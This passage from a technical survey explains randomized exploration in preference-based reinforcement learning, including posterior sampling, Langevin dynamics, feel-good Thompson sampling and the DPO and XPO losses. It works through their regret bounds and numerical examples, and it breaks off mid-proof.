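Rohatgi and Foster's two-context regression oracle makes reward-free exploration possible in block MDPs, but the computation needed to run the oracle also matters. Assuming that a learner can plan for one reward is weaker than assuming that it can do reward-free exploration, since a learner that has explored everything can plan for any reward afterwards. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume only a planning oracle and use noise to explore. They note that in practice developers can use standard policy optimization methods, such as PPO, instead of the oracle.

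## Exploring by random noise or posterior sampling

The optimistic step is hard because the learner has to search for the most favourable function in its confidence set. Randomized algorithms avoid this search by drawing one plausible reward function at random in each round and planning as if it were true, which is an ordinary planning problem. At first the draws differ widely, and the learner tries many policies. As comparisons accumulate, the draws become more alike and the learner settles on good policies. William Thompson proposed this method in 1933, and it is called Thompson sampling or posterior sampling.

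*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) applies posterior sampling to comparisons of trajectories in tabular problems. Each round, the algorithm draws two models, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. It finds the best policy for each model by dynamic programming, runs both policies, and receives a preference between the two resulting trajectories. To infer rewards for single steps from these preferences, it counts how often each trajectory visits each state-action pair and fits a linear regression of the preferences on the differences in counts. The regression yields a Gaussian distribution over rewards, from which the algorithm draws the rewards for its next two models.

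The proof uses the ratio of an episode's squared regret to the information the episode provides about the best policy. With S states, A actions and known transitions, this ratio is at most SA/2. The total information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of policies, so the regret over K episodes is at most √(SA/2 × log(number of policies) × K). The ten-state problem with two actions and five steps has about 10^15 policies that depend only on the current state and step, so the bound is about 19√K.

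However, this bound requires known transitions, and one of the two policies must always be drawn from a fixed distribution. For the full algorithm, Novoseller and colleagues prove only a limiting rate, without bounding how many rounds it takes to reach it. They also assume that win probabilities are linear in the reward gap, which excludes the Bradley–Terry model.

### PR-LSVI

Wu and Sun give a guarantee for any number of rounds that also covers the Bradley–Terry model. Their algorithm, Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration (PR-LSVI), is for linear MDPs, which include tabular problems as a special case. Each round has five steps:

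1. Fit the reward vector θ̂ to the past comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Add Gaussian noise to θ̂, with more noise in directions that the comparisons have covered poorly. The shape of the noise comes from the differences in total features between the compared trajectories.
3. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, estimate the value of the next state by least squares, and add fresh noise to reflect uncertainty about the transitions.
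4. Run the policy that is best under these noisy values, and also run the policy from the previous round.
5. Draw pairs of reward vectors from the distribution in step 2, and average how much they disagree about the reward gap between the two trajectories. Ask for a comparison only if the average exceeds a threshold ε.

In step 3, noise can produce absurd values for state-action pairs that the learner has rarely tried. PR-LSVI replaces these values with the highest future reward still possible, a form of local optimism. Clipping every value to the possible range instead would bias the noise and invalidate the proof.

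In step 4, the previous policy's regret is the new policy's regret from one round earlier, so the proof needs to bound only one of them. The proof later uses the fact that the previous policy does not depend on the current noise.

Step 5 serves the same purpose as the search for disagreement in P2R and AURORA, but it only requires computing an average. A hundred pairs of draws are enough to estimate that average to within about 8%.

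With high probability, over T rounds of H steps,

regret ≤ Õ(εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³) and queries ≤ Õ(d⁴γ⁴/ε²),

where γ = √(κ + B²) and B is an upper limit on the length of the true reward vector. If ε is T^(−β), with β at most 1/2, the regret grows as T^(1−β) and the query bound as T^(2β). This matches the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues in its dependence on T.

According to Wu and Sun, PR-LSVI was the first preference-based algorithm, even for tabular problems, to combine polynomial running time with worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T. But the polynomials are large. With d = 10 features, H = 5 steps, κ = 150 and B = 5, the last term of the regret bound is about 5 × 10^15, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret cannot exceed 10 per round, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 500 trillion rounds. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence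 on d and H may be loose.

### Why noise is easier to plan for than a bonus

The noise in step 2 reflects uncertainty about whole trajectories, but the drawn vector θ̃ still gives every step its own reward, θ̃ · φ(s, a). A trajectory's total reward is the sum of these step rewards, so dynamic programming works as usual.

Suppose past comparisons show that two steps are worth 1 together but not how much each contributes. One draw may give them rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.3 and 0.7. The individual rewards vary a lot between draws, but their sum stays near 1. A policy that includes both steps therefore looks about equally good under every draw, while a policy that includes only one looks very good under some draws, and the learner will then try it.

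An optimistic bonus is the length of a total feature vector. Maximizing this length does not split into a separate decision for each step, as the example with three vectors at 120 degrees showed.

### Sampling a reward and calling a planner

Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), the algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, fits the reward parameters θ̂ by logistic regression, draws θ̃ from a Gaussian centred on θ̂, and then passes θ̃ to a planning oracle. It compares a trajectory from the resulting policy with one from the previous policy. The rewards must be linear in d known features, but the transitions can take any form the oracle can handle.

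RPO's regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. PR-LSVI's leading term grows as d³ instead of d^(3/2), which makes the d-dependent factor about 32 times larger with ten features. Both bounds contain √κ, which is about 150 when κ is 22,000.

RPO's regret bound does not count any episodes the oracle uses. The oracle must find a policy within 1/√T of the best for the drawn reward. If it has to explore unknown transitions, standard algorithms need on the order of T episodes per call, or T² over all rounds. The learner could explore once without a reward and reuse the result, but this requires the stronger oracle for reward-free exploration.

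### How often a draw is optimistic

Let π′ be the previous policy, and let Δ(θ) be the largest advantage over π′ that any policy has under the reward vector θ:

Δ(θ) = max over π of θ · (φ(π) − φ(π′)).

If π is the best policy for the draw θ̃, its regret is

[Δ(θ⋆) − Δ(θ̃)] + (θ̃ − θ⋆) · (φ(π) − φ(π′)).

The second term is the error in the predicted reward gap between the two policies that the learner is about to compare. In an optimistic algorithm, the first term is never positive. RPO has no such guarantee, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use an argument from earlier work on linear bandits to show that the first term is zero or negative with at least a fixed probability in every round.

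The true vector θ⋆ lies in an ellipsoid around θ̂ with high probability, so it is enough for Δ(θ̃) to be at least as large as the maximum of Δ over this ellipsoid. RPO shapes its noise to match the ellipsoid. After a change of coordinates, the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1, and the draw becomes a vector z of independent standard normal numbers. The proof then has three steps:

1. Δ is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. Its maximum over the ball is at some point u on the surface.
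2. A convex function is never below its tangent plane. At u, the plane can only slope upwards in the direction of u itself, because otherwise some other point of the ball would have a higher value. So for some λ ≥ 0, Δ(z) ≥ Δ(u) + λ(u · z − 1).
3. If u · z is at least 1, then Δ(z) is at least Δ(u), and the draw is optimistic.

Because u has length 1, u · z is a standard normal variable. The paper shows that u · z is at least 1 with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 0.086. The exact probability is about 0.159. The argument also requires Δ to be fixed before the draw, so π′ must not depend on the current noise.

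Convexity made the optimistic maximization hard, but it helps here because the learner never has to find u. In the example with three vectors, before there is any data, the longest total has length 2. A drawn vector is optimistic whenever its length is at least 1.155, which happens 51% of the time. The draw only has to make some policy look as good as the optimistic learner's choice would, so drawing a vector does not solve the maximum-cut problem in larger graphs.

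The remaining draws may be pessimistic, but they add limited regret. In such a round, the first term is at most proportional to the average uncertainty about the policies that an optimistic draw would have produced. Since at least 8.6% of draws are optimistic, this average is at most 12 times the average uncertainty about the policy the learner runs. Running that policy yields a comparison, which reduces the uncertainty.

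### What randomization costs

A Gaussian draw in d dimensions typically lands about √d times as far from the centre as the edge of the ellipsoid, so both terms of the regret can be larger by this factor. The ellipsoid's radius is of order √(κd), the draws multiply it by √d, and the uncertainties add up to about √(dT) over T rounds, so the regret bound is of order √(κd³T). An optimistic learner with the same ellipsoid avoids the extra factor of √d, which is about 3 with ten features and about 32 with a thousand.

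Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe the extra √d as inherent to this type of algorithm, though they cite a 2025 result that removes it for certain linear bandits. That result's assumptions do not carry over directly to trajectory comparisons.

RPO also has a version for learners judged only on their final policy. It draws θ̃ around zero instead of θ̂, so it ignores what it has learned about which policies are good. Its regret during learning may grow in proportion to T, but it finds a policy within ε of the best after about κd³/ε² comparisons. REGIME needs about κ²d²/ε², which is more whenever κ exceeds d. With ten features, κ = 150 and ε = 0.1, this version of RPO needs 15 million comparisons and REGIME needs 225 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

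### Asking in batches

RPO requests a comparison in every round and waits for the result. A second algorithm by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues collects many pairs of trajectories before requesting any comparisons. It measures the information in the feature differences by the determinant of a d × d matrix, and requests comparisons only when this determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last batch. With C = 1 and ten features, scaled so that each trajectory's summed feature vector has length at most 1, a million rounds need only about 170 batches. People can judge all the pairs in a batch at the same time. The regret bound grows by a factor of √(1 + C), which is about 1.4 when C = 1.

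The algorithm also uses a method from experimental design to choose which pairs of trajectories to ask about. It repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant most, and stops once the selected pairs are as informative as asking about every pair once. If many trajectories are similar, a few questions may be enough. In the worst case, the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues rules out any large reduction in the number of questions. The method may also pick the same pair several times, which helps only if the repeated judgments are independent.

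### General classes and Bayesian regret

The proof that draws are often optimistic requires rewards that are linear in θ. With a neural network, the best achievable value is generally not a convex function of the weights, and the plausible weights do not form an ellipsoid. For general classes, Wu and Sun therefore assume that the true reward function and transition model are drawn from a known prior distribution.

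Their algorithm, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), starts from this prior. After each round, it computes the posterior by reweighting each candidate by the probability of the new observations under that candidate. It then draws one reward function and one transition model from the posterior, plans a policy for them, and compares that policy with the previous one. The query rule is the same as in PR-LSVI, with posterior draws in place of Gaussian ones.

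The prior makes optimism unnecessary. Given the data, the drawn reward function r and the true function r⋆ have the same distribution. Suppose for simplicity that the learner knows the transitions, and let V_r(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under r. On average, the best policy is worth as much under r⋆ as the chosen policy π is under r. The previous policy π′ depends only on past data, so on average it is also worth the same under both. The expected regret of π is therefore

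E[(V_r(π) − V_r(π′)) − (V_r⋆(π) − V_r⋆(π′))],

which is the error in the predicted gap between the two policies that the learner compares. There is no separate term for pessimism.

The expected regret over T rounds is at most

Õ(εT + H²d_P√(T log N_P) + κd_R√(T log N_R)).

Here d_P and d_R are eluder dimensions for the transition models and for the reward gaps between trajectories. N_P and N_R measure the sizes of the two classes. Wu and Sun use a version of the eluder dimension that is never larger than the usual one. The expected number of queries is at most of order κ²d log(N_R)/ε², where d is the usual eluder dimension for reward gaps.

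This guarantee is weaker than a worst-case one because it averages over the prior. An algorithm with an average regret of 1,000 can still have a regret of a million on a reward function whose prior probability is 0.1%. If the prior is wrong, the theorem gives no guarantee, and nobody knows what distribution human preferences come from.

PbTS can also handle judges who score a trajectory as a whole instead of adding up rewards for each step, but planning for such a reward may be intractable even in tabular problems.

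### Drawing value functions instead of models

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) replaces the reward and transition models with a single Q-function. The algorithm draws a Q-function from the posterior, takes the action with the highest value in every state, and compares the resulting policy with the previous one. The regret is of order H√(dTβ), where d is the Bellman eluder dimension, a version of the eluder dimension for errors in Bellman updates. The factor β grows with κ² and the logarithm of the size of the class.

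The algorithm avoids sampling a transition model, but it still needs the transition probabilities to compute the posterior, because it finds the reward that a Q-function implies for a step by subtracting the expected value of the next state. Feng and Fu assume for simplicity that these probabilities are available, and suggest estimating them by counting visits, which is practical only when there are few states.

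The theorem also depends on an enlarged function class that contains every posterior average the algorithm might produce. For linear functions, the enlarged class is still linear. For a finite class, T comparisons can have 2^T possible outcomes, each with its own posterior, so the logarithm of the enlarged class's size may grow in proportion to T. Feng and Fu acknowledge that the regret bound may then be linear in T, which gives no useful guarantee for the simplest kind of general class.

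### Sampling to find the best policy

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that starts with a dataset of earlier comparisons and is judged only on its final policy. The algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), updates its prior with this dataset. In each episode, it draws two models independently and compares their best policies, much as Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm does. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable model. The approach comes from top-two Thompson sampling, a method for identifying the best action in a bandit problem by testing the leading candidates against each other.

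With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the final policy is worse than the best policy by at most order √(δ₂S²AH³/K), up to logarithmic factors. The factor δ₂ shrinks exponentially with the number of earlier comparisons, at a rate that depends on how reliable the rater was.

This factor is hard to accept as stated because δ₂ does not depend on the number of states. Suppose each episode has one step and starts in one of 10,000 states. With 1,000 comparisons from a reliable rater, the bound is practically zero, yet the dataset covers at most 2,000 of the states, so the learner has no information about the best action in the others.

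Like all these posterior methods, PSPL has no simple formula for drawing from its posterior. The prior over rewards is Gaussian, but the posterior stops being Gaussian after a single Bradley–Terry comparison. The practical version of PSPL therefore uses bootstrapping. It keeps each new comparison with probability 75% and each earlier one with probability 60%, adds noise to the terms for the prior, and finds the model that best fits the result. It treats this model as a posterior draw, although the theorem assumes exact draws.

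### The cost of a posterior draw

PbTS and Feng and Fu's algorithm need exact draws from the posterior, which both papers identify as the computational bottleneck. PR-LSVI and RPO avoid this problem because their noise is Gaussian by design, and drawing it takes at most about d³ operations.

For a finite class, the learner can store a probability for every function, but this is as impractical for large classes as storing the weights of SparringEXP4.P. For linear rewards under the Bradley–Terry model with a Gaussian prior, the logarithm of the posterior is concave, and polynomial-time sampling methods exist. A neural network's posterior may have many separate peaks, and a sampler that starts near one of them may never reach the others. If it misses the region that contains the true function, the draw and the truth no longer have the same distribution, and the regret argument fails. Langevin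 sampling, the subject of the next section, is meant to produce approximate draws by adding noise to gradient descent.

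## Approximate sampling with Langevin dynamics

Langevin sampling draws approximately from a posterior over a network's weights, using only gradients of the loss, which developers already compute for training. It starts from some weights θ and repeats the update

θ ← θ − h∇U(θ) + √(2h) ξ.

Here h is the step size, ξ is a vector of fresh standard normal numbers, and U is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

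U(θ) = − Σ log σ(r_θ(x, winner) − r_θ(x, loser)) − log p₀(θ),

where p₀ is the prior. The sum is the usual training loss, so without the noise term this is ordinary gradient descent.

Suppose action a has reward θ, action b has reward 0, and a has won seven of ten comparisons. With a standard normal prior, the gradient of U is 10σ(θ) − 7 + θ. At θ = 0 this is −2, so a step of size 0.1 moves θ up by 0.2. The noise is 0.447 times a random number. If that number is 0.5, θ becomes 0.424. The gradient there is −0.53, which moves θ up by 0.053. If the next random number is −1.2, the noise moves θ down by 0.537, to −0.06.

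Gradient descent would converge to 0.58, the peak of the posterior. With added noise, it keeps moving around this peak, and after enough steps its position is approximately a posterior draw. The posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.55. The draws are about 9% too spread out at step size h = 0.1 and 1% at h = 0.01, but with the smaller step size, the effect of the starting point takes over ten times as many steps to fade. The Metropolis-adjusted version removes this excess spread by sometimes rejecting a step, but it has to evaluate the loss at every step.

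### How many steps a sample takes

If rewards are linear in θ and the prior is Gaussian, U is convex and the number of steps is polynomial. The number of steps depends mainly on the condition number, which is the ratio of U's largest curvature to its smallest. The step size has to be small enough for the direction with the largest curvature, so the sampler moves slowly along the direction with the smallest.

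Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits*, calculate how many steps the learner needs in each round for linear bandits with numerical rewards. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and noise of size 1, the learner needs about nine times as many steps as the condition number. If the data cover one direction 1,000 times as well as another, that is about 9,000 steps before each decision. In the worst case, the condition number grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With enough steps, the regret is of order d^(3/2)√T with d features and T rounds, the same as the best bound for exact Thompson sampling. They also note that the posterior is log-concave for logistic models, but they prove no regret bound for these.

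Near-certain comparisons make sampling slower because they add little curvature. The curvature a comparison adds is proportional to the slope of the logistic function at its reward gap, so a comparison with a gap of 10 adds about 1/5,500 as much as one with a gap of zero and the same feature difference.

For a neural network, U may have several valleys separated by ridges. The sampler crosses a ridge only through an unlikely run of noise, and the expected crossing time grows exponentially with the ridge's height. Suppose the average loss per comparison is 0.1 higher on the ridge than in the valleys on either side. After 100 comparisons, the ridge has a height of 10 and a crossing takes on the order of e^10, or 22,000, time units. After 500 comparisons, a crossing takes on the order of e^50, or 5 × 10^21. Convergence theorems for non-convex losses guarantee a good sample after enough steps,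 but the number of steps required can be this large.

A sampler that stays in one valley explores poorly when the valleys represent different reward functions that fit the data equally well, because the learner should act on each function about equally often to find out which is right. Missing a valley is harmless if both represent the same function, as when two hidden units of a network are swapped.

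### How accurate each sample must be

The regret proof for PbTS assumes that, given the data, the drawn reward function has the same distribution as the true one. An approximate draw violates this assumption by at most its total variation error, the largest difference between the probabilities that the approximate and exact distributions assign to any event. The extra regret is therefore at most proportional to the sum of these errors over all rounds.

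*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) shows that the extra regret can be this large. In its example, one arm has an average reward of 1 and the other 0. The sampler is exact except that, with a small probability, it gives the worse arm a value of 2, and the learner then usually picks that arm. If this error probability stays at 1%, it adds about 10,000 to the regret over a million rounds. An error probability of 1/√t in round t adds about 2,000, and one of 1/t adds about 14. To keep √T regret in such cases, the error must shrink at least as fast as 1/√t.

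*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for α-divergences, a family of measures that many approximation methods minimize. It proves that a small constant error in every round can produce regret proportional to T. For some of these measures, choosing arms uniformly at random in about log T rounds restores sublinear regret. This works with a few arms but not with all the possible responses of a language model. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) gives bounds for linear bandits that hold for any approximation method meeting its condition on the error, and notes that limiting a single α-divergence is not enough.

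Mazumdar and colleagues also prove that the sampler can achieve regret of order log T with a constant number of steps per round, each using a constant amount of data. This is possible because the posterior changes little after one new observation, so the sampler can start from the previous round's sample. The samples can be off by about the width of the posterior, which shrinks as 1/√n after n observations of an arm.

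However, this theorem requires each observation to add curvature in every direction of the arm's parameters. A comparison adds curvature only along the difference between two feature vectors, so the theorem does not cover preference learning with shared features.

### Why exact posterior sampling can still fail

Even an exact sampler can explore too little. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two actions and a uniform prior over N candidate reward functions. Every candidate assigns action 1 a reward of 0.5. The true function assigns action 2 a reward of 1, while every other candidate assigns it at most 0.4.

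Thompson sampling tries action 2 only if it draws the true function, which happens with probability 1/N. Otherwise it plays action 1 and learns nothing, because all candidates agree about action 1. With a million candidates, the expected regret over a million rounds is at least 184,000. An optimistic learner would try action 2 in the first round. The guarantee for PbTS does not rule out this failure, because it only covers the average over the prior.

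Zhang's remedy, feel-good Thompson sampling, tilts the posterior towards functions that promise high rewards. It draws θ with probability proportional to

p₀(θ) exp(− Σ [η(f_θ(x, a) − r)² − λ max over a′ of f_θ(x, a′)]),

where the sum runs over past rounds and r is the observed reward. The first term in the brackets penalizes bad predictions. The second, which Zhang caps at a constant, favours functions whose best action looked good in past contexts. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary Thompson sampling.

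In the example, the true function's best action has value 1, and every other candidate's best action has value 0.5. With λ = 1/√T = 0.001, each round multiplies the true function's relative weight by exp(0.0005). After about 28,000 rounds, it weighs as much as the other candidates combined, even ignoring what the learner discovers by trying action 2. The regret up to then is at most about 14,000.

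Zhang proves a regret bound of order √(KT log N) for K actions and N functions, the rate that SquareCB achieves with a regression oracle. For linear bandits, the bound is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, so the tilt removes the extra factor of √d that randomization usually adds. The proofs assume exact samples.

### The tilt for comparisons

Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapt the method to Bradley–Terry comparisons. In each round, their algorithm, FGTS.CDB, independently draws two reward functions and plays the best action under each. Each draw has its own posterior, whose negative logarithm is

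U(θ) = Σ [− η log σ(r_θ(winner) − r_θ(loser)) − μ(max over a of r_θ(a) − r_θ(rival))] − log p₀(θ).

The rival is the other draw's action in that past round. The tilt therefore favors a predicted advantage over the rival rather than a high absolute reward, which comparisons cannot measure.

The proof also relies on this choice. Each draw has an error in its predicted gap between the two actions, and an optimism, which is how much it overestimates the best possible advantage over the rival. The average regret of the two actions equals the error minus the optimism, averaged over the two draws. The tilt keeps the optimism from being too negative. Li and colleagues bound the prediction error by the squared error that a fresh posterior draw would make on the same pair, and the likelihood term controls that squared error over the rounds. Because the rival comes from the other draw, which is independent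 given the past, they can average a draw's optimism over the posterior with the rival held fixed.

For linear rewards between −B and B with d features, the regret over T rounds is at most about 10e^B d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The factor e^B is about √κ, so the bound depends on κ in the same way as RPO's. With ten features and B = 5, the bound is uninformative for about the first two million rounds. A version of the bound covers nonlinear rewards, but without further structure its complexity measure can grow with the square of the number of actions.

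The theorem assumes exact samples, and the tilt makes these harder to obtain. For linear rewards, the largest advantage over the rival is a convex function of θ. U subtracts this function, so U may no longer be convex, and the polynomial bounds on the number of Langevin steps no longer apply. The nonconvexity is milder than in optimistic algorithms, since μ is only of order 1/√T. Computing each gradient also requires finding the best action in every past context, which is impossible to do exactly over all of a language model's responses.

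Li and colleagues implemented FGTS.CDB with Langevin steps and tested it on simulated comparisons, with 32 actions, up to 15 features and 2,500 rounds. Its regret was much lower than that of three algorithms based on confidence bounds. It also did well without the tilt.

These tests provide little evidence of how accurate the sampling is. The step size started at 0.005 and shrank by 1% per round, so by round 1,000 it was about 2 × 10^−7. By that point, the sampler's position barely changed between rounds unless it took thousands of steps in each one. The algorithm may have explored early and played its best guess afterwards.

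### Multi-step problems

*Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan et al., 2023) applies Langevin sampling to reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. Like PR-LSVI, its algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode, but at each step it samples a Q-function by noisy gradient descent on the squared error between the Q-function and its Bellman update. It then acts greedily with respect to these Q-functions.

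In linear MDPs, the regret is of order d^(3/2)H^(3/2)√T, where T is the total number of steps across all episodes. The number of gradient updates per episode is again proportional to the condition number. As stated, the theorem holds with probability at most about 88%, because it relies on a single draw being optimistic. Taking the highest of several sampled Q-functions raises this probability.

Ishfaq and colleagues also built a version for deep networks, which uses the Adam optimizer to adapt the step size for each weight. They tested it on a chain of up to 100 states, where the agent starts near the left end and can earn a reward of 0.001 there or a reward of 1 at the far right. Random moves almost never reach the right end within an episode. The Langevin agent performed well even on the longest chains, while two other exploration methods got worse. On eight Atari games that are hard to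 explore, it was competitive with seven baselines and clearly ahead in two of the games.

For the Atari games, the agent took only one noisy gradient step per update, so the theory gives no reason to think that its Q-functions were accurate posterior samples.

A learner could apply the method to preferences by sampling a reward model's weights from the Bradley–Terry posterior and passing the resulting reward to a planner. For a language model, planning means training a policy for each sampled reward, which could take far more compute than the sampling.

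### Refitting on perturbed data

Another way to get a random but plausible function is to perturb the data and fit the model again. For linear rewards with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, this can give exact posterior samples. The learner adds fresh noise of the same variance σ² to every observed reward, draws a vector θ₀ from the prior, and minimizes

Σ (θ · x − r − noise)²/σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/σ₀²,

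where σ₀² is the prior variance. The solution is a linear function of Gaussian noise, so it is Gaussian too. Its average is the posterior mean because the added noise averages to zero. Let V = Σ xxᵀ/σ² + I/σ₀². The minimization multiplies the combined noise, which has covariance V, by V⁻¹, so the solution has covariance V⁻¹VV⁻¹ = V⁻¹, as the posterior does.

Comparisons have only two outcomes, so adding Gaussian noise to them makes little sense. A learner can instead give each comparison a random weight, for instance from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and refit the reward. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and there are many comparisons, linear rewards refitted this way have approximately the same spread as the posterior, because the variance of a comparison's gradient then equals the average curvature it adds to the loss. This argument relies on a large sample and a posterior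 with a single peak, so it does not extend to neural networks in general.

With little data, reweighting alone can be badly overconfident. If a has beaten b three times out of three, every reweighted dataset still contains only wins for a, so every refit ranks a first. But under a standard normal prior on the reward gap, the posterior probability that b is better is about 12%. If θ₀ is also drawn at random, refits rank b first with roughly this probability. Zhang points out, however, that perturbing past data does not help in the example with two actions, since all the candidates still fit the data on action 1 equally well.

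Perturbation also has guarantees in some multi-step problems. For linear MDPs, Ishfaq and colleagues cite an algorithm that perturbs rewards and has the same regret bound as their Langevin method. They consider it burdensome in practice because it needs fresh noise for the whole history each time, whereas Langevin sampling continues from the current weights. Among methods that learn from comparisons, PSPL uses bootstrapping, which is a form of perturbed refitting. CoLSTIM, which Li and colleagues tested, instead perturbs the estimated reward of every action when choosing the first action of a pair, so it is feasible only when the number of actions is limited.

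An ensemble of separately trained models can serve as a small, fixed set of approximate samples. However, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble for caution instead of exploration.

### Comparisons between samplers

Xu and colleagues compared their Langevin method with NeuralTS, which samples from a Gaussian approximation, on an image dataset. Over 1,000 rounds, the Langevin method took 9 seconds to choose actions, compared with 174 for NeuralTS, but the total time fell only from 776 to 663 seconds because training took up most of it. The Langevin method also had lower regret than the other neural methods on four datasets with fewer features.

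*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) reports less favourable results from a broader comparison of many samplers on bandits with numerical rewards. In a linear problem with 20 parameters, plain Langevin sampling had an average regret of 63 and the Metropolis-adjusted version 61. Thompson sampling with exact Gaussian draws had a regret of 115, so a sampler's low regret is not evidence that it samples accurately. A version of Langevin sampling with variance-reduced gradients, which take less computation, had a regret of 73 with 20 parameters but over 19,000 with 40.

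The effect of the tilt depended on its size. In the 20-parameter problem, a tilt of λ = 0.01 (1/√T for the test's 10,000 rounds) made no difference to plain Langevin sampling. Regret fell to 51 at λ = 0.1 but rose to 236 at 0.5 and 613 at 1. A tilt of 0.5 made Langevin sampling worse in every linear test. In a logistic problem, it lowered regret from 203 to 185, well within the variation between runs. Anand and Liaw's abstract nonetheless describes the tilt as generally better in linear and logistic problems.

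For neural networks, they turned classification datasets into bandit problems in which the learner earns 1 for choosing the correct class. The ε-greedy method in the last column normally takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. The figures are average regret over five runs:

| Dataset | Langevin | Langevin with tilt | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 | 3,505 | 2,658 |
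| Covertype | 7,594 | 7,568 | 4,629 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 | 2,198 | 2,005 |
| Mushroom | 351 | 435 | 154 |
| Shuttle | 210 | 214 | 372 |
| MNIST | 1,706 | 2,882 | 1,905 |

The tilt never helped much and sometimes did serious harm, though the results on Adult and MNIST varied widely between runs. Anand and Liaw suggest that training on random batches of data already makes a network explore, and that the tilt then pushes the sampler towards functions that fit poorly.

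ε-greedy had lower regret than plain Langevin sampling on three of the six datasets. Xu and colleagues had found Langevin sampling better on all three. Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement, since Anand and Liaw report that the samplers are sensitive to learning rates and batch noise and that they searched only a modest range of settings.

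## Putting optimism or pessimism into the training loss

The algorithms so far first choose a reward function, by an optimistic search or a random draw, and then find a policy for it. But developers usually train language models with a penalty for departing from the reference model, the model they start from. Under this penalty, every policy is the best policy for some reward function. An algorithm can therefore search over policies alone and include optimism as one extra term in an ordinary loss.

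### How a policy encodes a reward

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability of response y under the policy and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. Regularized training maximizes

J(r, π) = average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π.

The average log ratio is the KL divergence of π from π_ref. The KL regularization strength β is the weight on this penalty, so a small β allows large departures. The best policy has an explicit formula:

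π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

To check this, we solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J gives β log Z − β KL(π‖π_r). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the best policy and its value is β log Z.

For example, suppose the reference model gives response A with probability 99% and B with probability 1%, and B's reward is higher by 5. The best policy gives B 60% of the time when β = 1 and 99.6% of the time when β = 0.5.

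Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method known as DPO, avoids the problem because comparisons depend only on differences in reward, and log Z cancels:

r(a) − r(b) = β log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π_r(b)/π_ref(b)).

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss:

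L_DPO(π) = − Σ log σ(β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))).

A language model can compute each of these probabilities by multiplying its token probabilities. DPO thus replaces two stages, fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy for it, with a single loss that gradient descent can minimize.

Xie and colleagues extend the identity to multi-step problems. For a trajectory τ, β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) equals the total reward minus a constant for the starting state, plus a sum of Bellman errors that are zero for the best policy. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore implicitly fits a Q-function. The identity holds for each trajectory only if transitions are deterministic, as they are for language models.

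### The XPO loss

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, repeats three steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
2. Ask which response is better, and add the comparison to the dataset.
3. Choose the policy in the class Π that minimizes L_DPO(π) + α Σ log π(ỹ), where the sum runs over all the reference model's responses ỹ so far.

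XPO finishes by returning the best of its policies, which it can identify with validation data. Setting α to zero makes it nearly the same as Online DPO, except that Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues prove that Online DPO can fail when the reference model rarely produces the best response.

The extra term rewards the policy for making the reference model's responses less likely. It isn't obvious that this is optimism, but it follows from the identity. The best achievable value is β log Z, which equals r(y) − β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) for every response y. Averaging over the reference model's responses gives

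value = average reference reward − β × (average of log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) over reference responses).

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, so the average reference reward can be set to zero. The value is then high exactly when the reference responses have low likelihood. Probabilities add up to one, so a policy that makes these responses less likely must make others more likely, and must encode a higher reward for those.

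In the example with A and B, suppose β = 1 and no comparison has yet included B. The data fit equally well whether B is better than A by 5 or worse by 5. The value is 0.86 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so the extra term favours the first. The resulting policy gives B 60% of the time, so the next comparisons will probably include it. The parameter α determines how much worse the fit to the data can be for a given increase in value.

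The regret proof splits the shortfall of a policy π in two, as the earlier proofs of optimism did. Let e(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r⋆(y) be the error in the encoded reward, and let π⋆ be the best regularized policy. Then

J(r⋆, π⋆) − J(r⋆, π) = β E_ref[log π(y) − log π⋆(y)] + E_π[e(y)] − E_ref[e(y)],

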